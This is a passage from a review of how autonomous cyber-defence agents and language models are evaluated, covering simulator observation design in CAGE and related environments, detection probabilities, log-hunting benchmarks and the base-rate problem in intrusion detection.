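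Le and Stadler compared their agent with CARDIFF, the top entry on the CAGE 2 leaderboard. Over 100 steps against Meander, their agent averaged −11.56 and CARDIFF averaged −16.6, so the penalty was about 30% smaller. Against B-line the difference was smaller, −12.82 compared with −13.76, and over 30 steps the two agents were level. History probably helps more against an attacker who wanders because the defender has more possible locations to track.

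But this agent's copy of the simulator includes the attacker's fixed strategy, which no SOC has, so the agent can work out exactly what this intruder might have done next. A designer can carefully restrict what the defender observes and still give it a perfect model of its opponent.

### Making detection unreliable

Oesch and colleagues modified CybORG so that they could set the probability of detecting each kind of attacker action. They chose values they considered realistic: 50% for adding a new user, 15% for a new process (a running program) and 5% for a new session (a login or similar connection). They then trained agents with different probabilities and compared the learning curves. Performance depended on the probabilities, and they concluded that an agent may fail on a real network if the detection probabilities there differ from those used in training.

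The three values were the researchers' own judgement, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect better than any particular size. Still, they give an idea of how different such a view is from the default. In the invented intrusion from earlier, the clerk's attachment starts a process, the intruder creates an account and then opens a session on the file server. If detections are independent, the defender sees at least one of these three events with probability

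1 − (0.85 × 0.50 × 0.95) ≈ 60%.

The defender sees all three in only about 1 case in 270. In 40% of cases, the intruder reaches the server without any alert. Real failures are often not independent. For example, if the laptop has no EDR, the tools are likely to miss everything that happens on it.

Oesch and colleagues also objected that CAGE 2 supplies what they describe as raw log data, which existing security products already turn into alerts, so an agent that starts from it has to relearn what those products do. They replaced this input with simulated detectors. A detector makes a random draw for each kind of record that ATT&CK links to a technique, and the defender receives an alert if any draw succeeds. A separate setting controls false alerts.

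In a test with 10 subnets and 100 million training steps, agents with the new view did slightly better than agents with the original one. This is useful evidence that alerts can contain enough information for an agent to learn from. But the detector in that test was perfect, so the result doesn't show how well an agent learns when detectors miss attacks and raise false alarms, the problems that led the researchers to change the view.

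### Cyberwheel and FARLAND

The Oak Ridge team built the same idea into a new environment, Cyberwheel. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), its agents receive what detectors produce from logs, train in simulation and are then tested on virtual machines with the same configuration. A real organisation could connect such an agent to the detection tools it already has. Setup takes work because somebody has to specify the network, the detectors and the rewards in detail, and the results still depend on the assumptions made about the detectors, according to the survey.

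Researchers can also use Cyberwheel to simulate a very small network. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) calls Cyberwheel a high-fidelity environment and reports experiments on a network of one router, three subnets and five hosts. Even when the alerts are realistic, a defender can follow them much more easily on five hosts than on five thousand.

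FARLAND, by Molina-Markham and colleagues, gives the designer more choice over what each party sees. The designer writes separate observation filters for the attacker, the users and the defender. Each filter is a function that takes the full network state and extracts what that party can see. For example, the defender may know every machine and connection, while the attacker has to discover them. The designer can also hide from the attacker which machines are decoys.

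In the tested example, a network of 10 machines, the defender received counts for each machine: how many file transfers, web requests and remote logins it started, how many of these failed, and how many "quiet or aggressive" reconnaissance events came from it. Most of these are ordinary traffic statistics, but the reconnaissance count requires a tool that can recognise a quiet scan.

Because the defender's view depends on activity, an attacker can influence it. Molina-Markham and colleagues trained a defender against an attacker that followed known techniques, and some versions of the defender learned to lure the attacker into a decoy network. They then let the attacker mix in actions that looked like those of normal users, which made the logs misleading without the attacker tampering with them. The defender failed to learn a suitable policy, and the attacker stole the real target file most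 of the time.

This trick would not fool a defender that reads the simulator's true state, because ordinary-looking traffic doesn't change the simulator's record of which machines are compromised. A test that gives the defender this view therefore cannot reveal the weakness, however skilled the attacker is.

### The divided view in CAGE 4

CAGE 4 comes closer to the conditions of a large organisation. It has five defending agents, each responsible for one to three zones of the network, and none can see the others' zones. Similarly, Organization A in the CISA exercise had several SOCs that could not see each other's consoles. The attacker in CAGE 4 starts in a contractor's network that nobody defends.

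*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) lists the other difficulties. Monitoring produces false alerts and misses real events. It reports only what is new in the current step, so an alert disappears from view unless the agent stores it. The attacker can choose a quick scan, which takes one step and raises an alert 75% of the time, or a stealthy scan, which takes three steps and raises an alert 25% of the time.

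Singh and colleagues gave the defender extra information in stages to measure how much it helped. They trained the same kind of agent each time, with a separate learner for each part of the network. The basic view contained the mission phase, the state of the subnets and one-step alerts about suspicious processes and connections.

| Added to the view | Further improvement in reward |
|---|---|
| Memory of alerts that the agent has not yet dealt with | 12% |
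| Malicious files found by analysing machines | 42% |
| Attempts to access decoys | 11% |

This is the clearest measurement of its kind in the CAGE literature. Knowing which machines contain malicious files helped far more than remembering old alerts. But the stages build on each other, so a different order could change the figures. For example, memory might help an agent more if it already has good evidence to remember.

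None of the three additions is strictly a magic observation, since real analysts also keep notes, examine files and plant decoys. But the simulator's file evidence is unusually good. The agent receives a code that ranks the evidence by stage of attack, with malicious files that have administrator rights at the top. A real analyst often has to decide whether an unfamiliar file is malicious at all. Some of the 42% may therefore come from giving the agent that answer in advance.

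Lower visibility did not always make the defender's task harder. Singh and colleagues' best agent averaged −99.5 against an attacker that always scanned stealthily and −118.2 against one that always scanned fast. The stealthy attacker raised fewer alerts but spent so long on each scan that it did less damage. Someone comparing only detection probabilities would have expected the agent to do worse against the stealthy attacker.

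The reward can also hide how badly an agent handles uncertain evidence. Two of their agents, both with the enlarged view, had almost the same average reward (−180 and −181.6), but the first restored or cleaned 28 uninfected machines per episode and the second fewer than four. An organisation would probably switch off an agent that caused 28 needless interruptions.

### Language models in CAGE 4

In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) put language models into the same game. The models could not use CybORG's strings of numbers, so the researchers translated each observation into text. At every step, a model received its name, the mission phase, its last action and whether it had worked, a list of suspicious events in its own zones, and messages from the other agents.

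CAGE 4 lets each agent send the others one byte per step, and Castro and colleagues designed a code for it. Five bits indicate whose zones malicious activity came from, two give the level of compromise in the sender's own zones, and one shows whether the sender is busy. An agent can report that an intruder has administrator rights somewhere in its zones, but not on which machine.

A team made up entirely of GPT-4o-mini agents scored an average of −2,547 against a range of attackers, while a team trained by reinforcement learning averaged −493. Against an attacker that focused on disrupting critical services, the language models did worse than no defence. They sometimes misread messages, for instance by confusing which agent had sent one.

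This comparison is weak evidence of what language models can do now. GPT-4o-mini was a small model from 2024, and far stronger ones have replaced it. The researchers also ran only two episodes per setting and deliberately left the scoring rules out of the prompt, whereas the other team had practised on those rules. The researchers themselves call the comparison unfair to a general-purpose model.

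The models also saw too little for the task. To save computing costs, Castro and colleagues sent each model a fixed set of instructions and the current observation, with no record of earlier steps beyond its last action. In the belief calculation, the belief of an agent in that position drops from 45% to 8.8% after one quiet step. They did not test a version with memory, so nobody knows how much of the gap memory would have closed.

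### Hidden information during training

A designer can also give an agent privileged information in training and remove it before the test. Training rewards already provide some of this information. CAGE 2 calculates its penalties from the true state, so they give the agent indirect information about compromises missing from its observations.

*Ask the Expert* uses this channel more directly. During training, a program breaks the penalty down into lists of compromised, newly compromised and clean machines. A language model reads selected lists and recommends actions, and the agent earns a small bonus for following the advice. The trained agent then works without the language model. In CAGE 2 against B-line, this agent scored −61.3 after 100,000 training steps, while an agent trained the ordinary way scored −89.7. After 300,000 steps the scores were −17.9 and −21.5, so the main benefit was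 faster learning.

The paper describes the penalty breakdown as visible to the defender. That may be fair within the game, but no real monitoring tool reports a penalty for each compromised machine. The method is legitimate as long as training stays in a simulator. An organisation that wanted to retrain the agent on its own network would not have this breakdown.

More information in training doesn't guarantee a better agent either. Singh and colleagues let the part of the program that judges the agents' actions see the whole network during training, while the agents kept their local views. These agents averaged −245.7 against the standard attacker, compared with −179.8 when the judging part was also limited to local views. The researchers suggest the agents could not make use of the shared information once they had to act without it.

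### The case for simple views

Researchers have good reasons for using simplified observations, most obviously speed. Sandoval and colleagues trained an agent on a single Apple M2 Pro chip that simulated 17 episodes per second. At that rate, their 300 rounds of 1,000 episodes would take about five hours. FARLAND takes 10 minutes per episode to emulate 10 machines, so the same 300,000 episodes would take 5.7 years on one emulated network. Running many networks in parallel shortens this but requires a lot of hardware. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023) reports training times of days to weeks for an attacking agent on an emulated network.

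Small views also make learning easier, because each additional field creates more situations that an agent has to meet in training before it can respond well. For this reason, Molina-Markham and colleagues accept that a defender may have to work from a subset of the available data. Singh and colleagues' best agent had a larger view, but the part of it that repaired machines saw only clear signs of compromise, not the other alerts.

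A shared simulator also lets researchers compare defensive methods, which they could not do if each team used its own private network. Kiely and colleagues received 18 agents for CAGE 2 and could evaluate 16 of them, running 1,000 episodes for each combination of attacker and episode length. Against the B-line attacker over 100 steps, average scores ranged from about −11 to about −30. The network, attackers and scoring were the same for every agent, so the spread is good evidence that the choice of method matters.

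However, Oesch and colleagues point out that results from different environments cannot be compared, because each represents the network, the observations and the rewards in its own way. Even results from environments with the same name may not be comparable. In CAGE 4, the best agent of Singh and colleagues averaged between −100 and −173 against four attackers, while the reinforcement-learning team in the Castro study averaged −493 against a set that included some of the same attackers. The agents differed in both training method and the form of their observations, and the published scores do not separate the effects of these differences.

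### Does the skill carry over?

The value of a simple view depends on whether agents trained with it work elsewhere. Hicks and colleagues make the more general point that a defending agent's usefulness on a real network depends on how well the training environment models that network. Many papers never test their agents outside the training environment. Some describe CybORG as if it had nearly closed the gap between simulation and real networks. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that CybORG's combination of a simulator and an emulator keeps this gap to a minimum.

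The evidence for that is thin. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) reports that about a third of the attempts to move agents from simulation to emulation failed in CybORG's early transfer test, which used a network of three machines in a line. The emulator was closed source, so outsiders could not easily repeat or extend the test, according to the review *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023). The same review found that the actions in Yawning Titan, another popular simulator, do not correspond to realistic ones at all.

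*NASimEmu* (2023) reports a more encouraging result, but for an attacking agent. After training in a simulator, the agent reached sensitive data on an emulated network of 10 machines after 17 steps. An attacker's view is much easier to simulate, because an attacker finds out whether a break-in worked by trying it, while a defender has to infer it from alerts. Even so, the agent had trouble when a network connection failed. Its observation didn't change, so it usually repeated the same action.

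In *Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023), Nyberg and Johnson found that their learned defense policies coped better with missed alerts in simulation than hand-written rules did. They expected performance to change with real alert patterns, and the later experiment on the Swedish range confirmed that it did.

That experiment is the best available test of a simplified view, because the two versions of the agent that Nyberg and colleagues compared differed only in whether their simulated reports contained errors. The version trained on error-free reports was better at stopping the intruder but lost far more points overall. With users active and the attacker exploring widely, it lost an average of 1,815 points to intrusions, compared with 3,032 for the version trained with errors, but it lost 12,456 to shutdowns and isolations, compared with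 5,565. Doing nothing lost 10,875 points, which was less than the error-free version lost to shutdowns and isolations alone, but more than the other version lost in total.

In training without errors, every report was true, so acting on all of them was a good policy. On the range, many reports came from users opening files and logging in. Against the more direct attacker, the presence of users raised costs by 109% for the version trained without errors and by 80% for the version trained with them. Both versions met more noise than they had trained for, since false alerts were about three times as frequent on the range as in training with errors.

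These results come from one network and one automated attack tool, so the exact effect sizes may not hold elsewhere. But most other experiments on emulated networks would not have shown the effect. Nyberg and colleagues found that all comparable studies used fewer than 10 machines, and at least one had no users on the network and did not mention false alerts.

The result also weakens the argument from speed. A simulator has to be fast, but generating a false alert takes only a random draw, which adds almost no computing time. Both versions of the agent trained for the same number of simulated steps. The better one trained on reports that were sometimes wrong, which did not require a slower or more detailed simulator.

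## How well do language models defend when stored logs are all they have?

Log-search benchmarks give the defending agent far more data than CAGE does and far less help in interpreting it. A language model receives a fixed set of records, often from real operating systems, and must work out what the intruder did. The attack is already over, so the model cannot stop it and is scored only on what it finds. The best published scores range from about 4% on one such test to 94% on another. The two tests used different models, but they also gave the models different information and required different kinds of answer.

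### Searching 100,000 records without an alert

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) reports the lowest scores, from a threat-hunting test built from a public collection of recorded attacks. The collection holds Windows event logs from 106 attack procedures covering 86 ATT&CK sub-techniques. A program combines the recordings into longer campaigns. It shifts their timestamps and disguises the names in them so that a model can't rely on having seen the originals in training.

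Each campaign becomes a database of 75,000 to 135,000 records. The agent searches it in SQL, the standard language for database queries, and uses the results to decide what to look for next. Chona and colleagues describe the task as free of guided questions and hints, though Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* mentions a threat briefing at the start. The same article gives a limit of 50 queries per hunt. To read the whole database within that limit, an agent would have to retrieve 1,500 to 2,700 records per query, so in practice it has to guess where to look.

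The agent answers with a list of exact timestamps, one for each event it considers malicious. In the invented intrusion, it would have to find when the intruder created the new account, among all the accounts that administrators created legitimately. It would also need timestamps for the login to the file server, the reading of the password memory and every other malicious event.

The answer key comes from detection rules written in Sigma, a common format that security staff use to write and share such rules. A SOC that ran the same rules would presumably have received many of these events as alerts. The model doesn't see the rules' output and has to reproduce it from raw records, even though real defenders can download the rules for free.

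### 4% or 46%?

The paper has two sets of results, both from April 2026. The abstract covers five models tested on 26 campaigns. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average, and no run by any model found them all. Chona and colleagues say a model should flag at least 50% of the malicious events in every ATT&CK tactic before it is left unsupervised in a SOC. Opus 4.6 reached that level on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it on none. The paper's third version, posted two days after the first, updated the leaderboard with newer models, but the abstract still describes five.

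The company behind the test, Simbian, announced results for eleven models. Opus 4.6 again came first, ahead of the newer Opus 4.7, which MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* lists among the models tested. Black Hat MEA reports these figures from more than 880 runs:

| Model | Malicious events flagged | Coverage score | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.49% | 0.46 | $17.98 |
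| GPT-5 | 2.24% | 0.17 | $1.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.44% | – | $0.19 |

Simbian's announcement led with the coverage score, which it describes as an average of 46% of attack evidence per tactic. *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 scored from 25% on its weakest tactic, data collection, to 63% on its strongest. The announcement does not define the score, but it must be something other than a simple share of malicious events, perhaps an average over campaigns or a measure that gives credit for a whole technique. If the model had flagged at least a quarter of the events in every tactic, it would have flagged at least a quarter overall, not 4.49%.

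The share of malicious records an agent flags can differ greatly from the share of attack steps it notices. Suppose ten steps of an attack leave four records each, and an eleventh step, in which a program opens one file after another, leaves 960. An agent that flags two records from each of the first ten steps and 20 from the eleventh has flagged only 40 of 1,000 malicious records, or 4%. But it has noticed every step, and an analyst could probably reconstruct the attack from its list. An agent that flags 40 records from the eleventh step alone also scores 4%, but it has missed the other ten steps.

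Simbian sells AI agents for SOCs, so it has a commercial interest in how people read these results. It argues in its announcement that a language model needs a "harness", software around the model that supplies context and organises the investigation. It also claims 95% accuracy at customers' sites with such techniques, but doesn't explain how it measured accuracy. That figure is not comparable with the 4%. The benchmark is easier to trust than the sales argument, since the recordings are public and the scoring follows fixed rules.

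SecurityInfoWatch's *Simbian launches new security benchmark with AI SOC LLM Leaderboard* describes an earlier test by the same company, in which the models investigated alerts in a laboratory copy of a company network and could retrieve data from its live tools. They completed between 61% and 67% of the tasks. The tasks and scoring also differed between the two tests, so the gap in results doesn't isolate the effect of having alerts and tools.

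### When the model gets a question

In many benchmarks, the agent answers set questions instead of searching freely for signs of an attack. For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, researchers staged attacks in a Microsoft cloud environment and collected 57 tables of logs from its security services. They linked related evidence in graphs and used these to generate 7,542 questions. The agent still has to search the tables with SQL, but the question specifies what to find.

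An evaluator's question can reveal part of the answer. Suppose the evaluator asks which account the intruder created in the invented intrusion. The agent now knows that there was an intruder and that one of the new accounts is malicious. If the database holds 100,000 records and 12 of them are account creations, the agent only has to search those 12. A hunter on a real network would first have to suspect that account creations were worth checking.

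Splunk, which makes a widely used SIEM, runs a competition called Boss of the SOC (BOTS), and the data from the first edition are public. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave that edition's 31 scored questions to recent language models. The agents could search the logs and look up addresses and files in outside databases. For 23 of the questions, they also received context from earlier questions. After a wrong answer, they received a hint, for which they lost some points. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points and GPT-5.6 Terra earned 92.1%. Claude Fable 5 earned 88.4% with only about three tool calls per question.

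These results show that strong models can search security logs efficiently when they know what to look for. The results somewhat overstate this skill because the data are old and public, and some models could answer many of the questions without seeing the logs.

CyberSOCEval, a 2025 benchmark by Deason and colleagues, is further removed from raw records, as it tests how well models understand malware analyses and threat-intelligence reports. Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge-IT*, objects that the benchmark mostly reduces an analyst's work to multiple choice, so the model never has to extract evidence from telemetry. The right answer is also among the options, so the model only has to recognise it.

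### When the model gets a place to look

A benchmark can also leave the model with little searching to do. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) presents AuditBench, which assumes that an alert has already led the analyst to a short stretch of operating-system log. In the scenarios from OpTC, a large public dataset of staged attacks, that stretch often lasts only 20 seconds. The model reads all of it in pieces, then has to judge whether the alert was genuine or find one kind of activity, such as a move to another machine.

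In the OpTC alert task, all five models detected all five attacks, but they also flagged harmless activity as malicious. Of 145 harmless pieces of log, GPT-5 flagged 12 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116. Flagging any one piece of an attack scenario counts as finding the attack, so a program that called everything malicious would also have found all five. When the models had to identify moves between machines, including the time and target of each, the best model found 7 of 19.

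GPT-5's false-alarm rate of about 8% is a serious problem at real alert volumes. The working SOC described earlier gets 24,000 alerts on a quiet day. If each alert led to one piece of log, and GPT-5 made errors at the same rate, it would pass on about 2,000 harmless alerts along with the two or three that mattered.

*SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a small window of records that the researchers have already selected from a known attack, so it doesn't have to search at all. Entries from the operating system, the application and the network are linked to each other. The model only has to decide how far the attack has got, and its options are preparation, execution, a visible result, or not enough evidence to tell. For example, an application log may show that someone requested a password file and that the server answered normally, but this doesn't prove that the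 server ran the command in the request. An operating-system record of the command and a network record of the file's contents would together prove it.

The best of eight models chose correctly in 96 of 216 cases (44.44%), compared with about 25% for guessing. The models had better evidence than most analysts, because the researchers connected the three sources using markers recorded during the attack. A SOC has to infer these connections from times and addresses that often don't match. Some errors may concern the exact boundaries between the researchers' four categories, but missing data is unlikely to explain the result.

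### When the model gets more than system logs

Flynt's OrgForge-IT simulates an office in which three employees become threats, one through carelessness and two on purpose. It generates 51 days of chat messages, emails, work tickets, phone records, logins and laptop activity. Each of the three employees behaves normally at first, so the agent can learn what is usual for that person. The agent needs this knowledge to detect some of the attacks. In a "ghost login", for example, someone logs in successfully and then does nothing, which is suspicious only if the agent knows what normally follows a login.

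Most models did well here. Flynt measures their final verdicts with the F1 score, which is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of culprits found, FP the number of false accusations and FN the number of culprits missed. Eight of the ten models had the same score, 0.80, for a first sorting of the records, but their verdicts then scored either 1.0 or 0.80. With three culprits, a model that finds two and makes one mistake scores 4/5 = 0.80, so a single decision may separate the two groups. The models differed far more in how much harmless activity they flagged along the way. Models with the same verdict score could be a hundred times apart.

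The simulation also makes part of the work easy. Records of suspicious logins include a field that marks the device as new or the address as anomalous, which a good login service might supply. But when an employee moves stolen files out of the company, the record also includes the day the employee began copying them. No monitoring tool could supply that date, so the field is a magic observation, though the benchmark otherwise resembles an analyst's real sources.

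In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents a copy of a compromised machine's disk, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. The agents had to report the intrusion and plan the clean-up. The strongest of 23 models, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 72.4% over detection and planning, and no model fully solved any of the ten cases. The agents reliably found what the alerts pointed to but often missed traces on the disk that had raised no alert. The alerts probably helped, though some of the difference may be because security products flag the more obvious traces.

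| Test | What the model sees | What it has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Defense Benchmark | 75,000 to 135,000 Windows records; 50 queries | Give the time of every malicious event | Best model: 4.49% of events |
| BOTS | Searchable logs, outside databases, hints | Answer 31 questions | Best model: 93.9% of points |
| AuditBench (OpTC part) | A short stretch of log around the suspicious activity | Judge an alert, or find one kind of activity | All attacks recognised in the alert task, with 8% to 80% false alarms; at best 7 of 19 moves between machines |
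| SecLog-Bench | Selected and linked records from a known attack | Choose one of four stages | Best model: 44.44% |
| OrgForge-IT | 51 days of messages, logins, calls and laptop activity | Identify three employees | Eight of ten models: F1 of 0.80 or 1.0 |
| SecRespond | A copy of the disk, alerts, scan results | Report the intrusion and plan the clean-up | Best model: 72.4% |

Models given more information do not always score higher in this table. SecLog-Bench prepares the evidence the most, but its top score is still low because the task requires a fine judgement. The percentages also measure different things, so the order of the rows does not show which test is hardest.

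### What a low score can mean

Some of the failure in the Cyber Defense Benchmark is clearly due to the models themselves. Jacobs reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro levelled off at around 2% and often ended the hunt early, apparently treating the task as complete. Missing alerts or inventories don't explain why an agent stops while it still has queries left. A different instruction might have kept it searching, but an agent that needs to be told to continue is not ready to work unsupervised.

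Missing context could explain another part. The model lacks the alerts and colleagues that an analyst has, and it probably sees little of what the same users do on ordinary days, because the recordings come from staged attacks. Without that baseline, it has to judge an event by whether it looks odd in general. AuditBench offers some evidence that models do this. Anand and colleagues examined the false alarms and found that unusual names and large numbers of events tended to trigger them. An analyst who had seen the same backup program run every night would have ignored it.

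Conventional detection software also struggles when it has few sources of data. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested rule-based, statistical and graph-based detectors on a simulated company with 35 sources of logs, and then on real data. The best detector found most of the simulated attacks while raising fewer than ten false alarms a day. On 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, with no other logs and no tables of who owned what, the detectors found red-team activity within that limit only once. Real data are also harder in other ways, but the result suggests that a single log may not contain enough information to distinguish an intruder from a legitimate user, whether a language model or conventional software analyzes it.

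However, context does not make up for a model's poor judgment. Canale also gave language models an alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and information about the people and machines involved. The models removed 90% of the false alarms they were shown, but they also dismissed 31% to 44% of the real attacks. When Gemini 4 was the last step in a pipeline whose fixed rules limited what it could dismiss, 61% of attacks reached the analysts, along with 5.8 false alarms a day.

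Strict scoring also accounts for part of the low figure, though how much is unknown. A SOC needs to know which machines and accounts an intruder has used, and it can often learn that from a few records, but the Cyber Defense Benchmark requires agents to find all the records of the attack. An answer key made from detection rules may also omit attack events that match no rule, so an agent that correctly flags one gets no credit.

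Simbian's announcement also doesn't include a score for people. A skilled hunter with 50 queries and no other help might flag 10% of the events or 80%. The 4% score therefore shows that the models missed most of the events, but we can't tell from it how far they fell short of a professional.

### The case for raw logs

A designer has good reason to withhold alerts, questions and preselected records, because only a test without them shows whether a model can form a suspicion by itself and follow it up. Alerts reflect the judgement of whoever wrote the detection rules, so an agent that receives them may score well because the rules are good. An agent would also learn what happened from the questions and where from the preselected records.

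This setup also resembles part of real SOC work. SOCs hunt for attacks without alerts because detection tools miss some, and the commercial products described earlier had rules for only about half of ATT&CK's techniques. An agent that needs an alert to start would not help with the rest.

This argument supports using the bare test to measure hunting, but not defence in general. Human hunters start without an alert, but they know their network and can check a suspicion against an inventory or with a colleague. The bare test leaves out that knowledge along with the hints. A model that scores 4% on it should not hunt alone through Windows logs, which is close to what Chona and colleagues conclude. The score doesn't show how the model would do in a SOC that gave it alerts and an inventory.

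The scores also predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and results on other tests suggest that newer models search much better.

### Changing the information but not the model

Every model in the Cyber Defense Benchmark gets the same records, so the gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 reflects the models and what they spent. No comparison between the benchmarks in the table holds the information constant. Opus 4.6 scored 4.49% on the Cyber Defense Benchmark and Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% on BOTS, but the two tests also differed in their logs, question format, hints, tools and scoring. To measure how much the available information affects performance, a researcher has to vary it while keeping the model and the attack the same.

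*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 intrusions reconstructed from published reports and hidden among 16.4 million log records, fewer than 0.07% of which belong to an attack. The agent starts from three leads, one from the intrusion and two from harmless activity, without knowing which is which. It then searches the logs and writes a report that cites records for each claim. The researchers repeat the investigation with different sets of logs, such as all records, only those from individual machines, only network records, or records with limited retention. Their main experiments cover ten intrusions and eleven models.

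For each action by the attacker, they worked out in advance which combinations of records would prove it. This lets them separate missing data from missing skill. Let N be the number of the attacker's actions, R the number that the available logs can prove, O the number for which the agent's searches returned sufficient records, and K the number for which its report cites them. Then

K/N = (R/N) × (O/R) × (K/O)

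The first factor, R/N, depends only on the logs, while the second measures the agent's search and the third its reporting. R/N was 97.3% with all logs, 85.3% with records from machines alone and 37.3% with network records alone. A report that proves 20% of all actions would therefore achieve about a fifth of what was possible with all logs, but more than half with network records alone, so the same raw score would represent much better work in the second case.

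Across all conditions, the models' searches returned sufficient evidence for an average of 44.3% of the provable actions, and their reports cited it for 25.0%. With all logs available, GPT-6 Astra's searches returned sufficient evidence for 80.3% of the provable actions, compared with the 16.4% that looking up the three leads alone would have produced. This measure is more lenient than the one in the Cyber Defense Benchmark, because it counts every record a search returns, even if the model overlooks it. Still, the result suggests that at least some language models can search logs.

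When the models lost the network records, the share of actions their reports proved fell only slightly, from 27.5% to 25.9%, counting only actions that were provable in both conditions. Which actions they proved changed more. The second reports lacked sufficient evidence for 35.5% of the actions proved in the first, but newly proved actions offset most of that loss. Some of this turnover is probably chance, since a language model rarely conducts the same investigation the same way twice.

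Some models even did better with less data. Wang and colleagues looked separately at actions for which the relevant evidence was the same with and without network records. Without those records, all five GPT models found sufficient evidence for more of these actions, possibly because they had fewer places to look. MiniMax-M3 found sufficient evidence for 40.6%, down from 62.5%. In one run, an agent built on MiniMax-M3 tried to query a web log that had been removed and never found the file record that would have answered its question.

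Smaller experiments compare alerts with logs directly. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), one intrusion left 3,694 log entries, of which only 158 (about 4%) fitted into a Claude model's input. From those raw entries, the model identified the victim's machine but missed the attacker's servers, which appeared later in the logs. Alerts from an intrusion detection system revealed the infected machine and the attacker's servers, but not whose account was involved. Each source supplied about 40% of the answers. A model that could retrieve relevant entries from all the logs avoided both problems.

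*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a fixed procedure that collects relevant log entries before the model judges an alert. Models using it recognised 93% of the malicious cases on average and called fewer than 1% of the harmless ones malicious, clearly outperforming a simpler baseline. The attacks were basic ones, such as repeated password guessing. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) also found that models did better with a set workflow than when reasoning freely. Some of the models' poor performance in open hunts may therefore come from lacking a procedure, which an organisation could supply, rather than from lacking skill.

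The form of the logs can affect how well a model does, even when their content stays the same. Researchers can turn raw logs into a graph, in which each line states that one program, file or connection acted on another. In *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026), a model asked to name the attacker's technique did much worse with raw logs than with a compact graph. This was largely because the raw logs exceeded the model's input limit in more than half the cases.

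AuditBench shows that some models do better with raw logs and others with the graph version. In five of the scenarios that Anand and colleagues recorded in their own laboratory, an attacker sets up a way to keep access to a machine. With the graph version, GPT-5 mini had the best result of any model, finding four of the five attacks with one false alarm, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst, finding four with eight false alarms. With raw logs, Gemini 2.5 Pro found all five with no false alarms, and GPT-5 mini found two. Five attacks are too few for a firm ranking, but an evaluator's choice of format would have changed which model came out best.

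## Can the test itself tip the defender off?

The test can also give a defending agent information unintentionally. The instructions may reveal that an attack took place, or the evaluator's method of producing the data may leave a mark on the attacker's records. Either can raise the agent's score without any gain in skill, and a reader who knows only which logs the agent could search can't tell that this happened.

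### What the prompt gives away

If an evaluator tells a language model that an intruder has broken into a network and asks it to find the traces, the model no longer has to decide whether anything is wrong, which a SOC has to judge for every alert. Even a prompt without hints can reveal that there was an attack. In the Cyber Defense Benchmark, for example, Chona and colleagues ask models to find malicious events, so a model can assume that there are some.

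The value of that assumption depends on the base rate, which is the share of cases that really are attacks. Take a detector that raises an alarm on 90% of attacks and on 5% of harmless cases. If half the cases in a test are attacks, the probability that an alarm is right is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 95%.

If 1 case in 10,000 is an attack, roughly the rate among the real SOC alerts described earlier, the probability is

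0.0001 × 0.9 / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.2%.

In both calculations, the detector's alarm is 18 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless case (0.9 / 0.05). An alarm therefore makes an attack likely when the odds start out even, but an attack is still very unlikely when they start at 1 to 9,999.

People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge such probabilities, an error called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works out the consequences for a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, where each intrusion leaves traces in ten records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine, even a detector that catches every malicious record can raise only about one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector that catches only 70% of malicious records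 does almost as well, with 58% of its alarms genuine. But at one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of alarms are genuine, even if the detector catches every malicious record. The share of alarms that would be genuine when attacks are this rare is the most important measure, and a test in which half the cases are attacks doesn't show it.

The base rate also determines how suspicious an agent should be. If a false alarm and a missed attack do equal damage, an agent facing even odds should raise an alarm whenever the evidence is more likely in an attack than in a harmless case. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the evidence should be about 10,000 times as likely in an attack. If a missed attack does 100 times as much damage as a false alarm, that threshold falls to about 100 times. An agent that has learned from its prompts to expect an attack every time would therefore raise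 far too many alarms in a SOC.

A prompt that mentions the attack is still fair in a test of investigation, since the people who reconstructed the Hugging Face intrusion also knew there had been one. But the score doesn't measure whether the agent would have noticed the attack unprompted.

### The Lincoln Laboratory data

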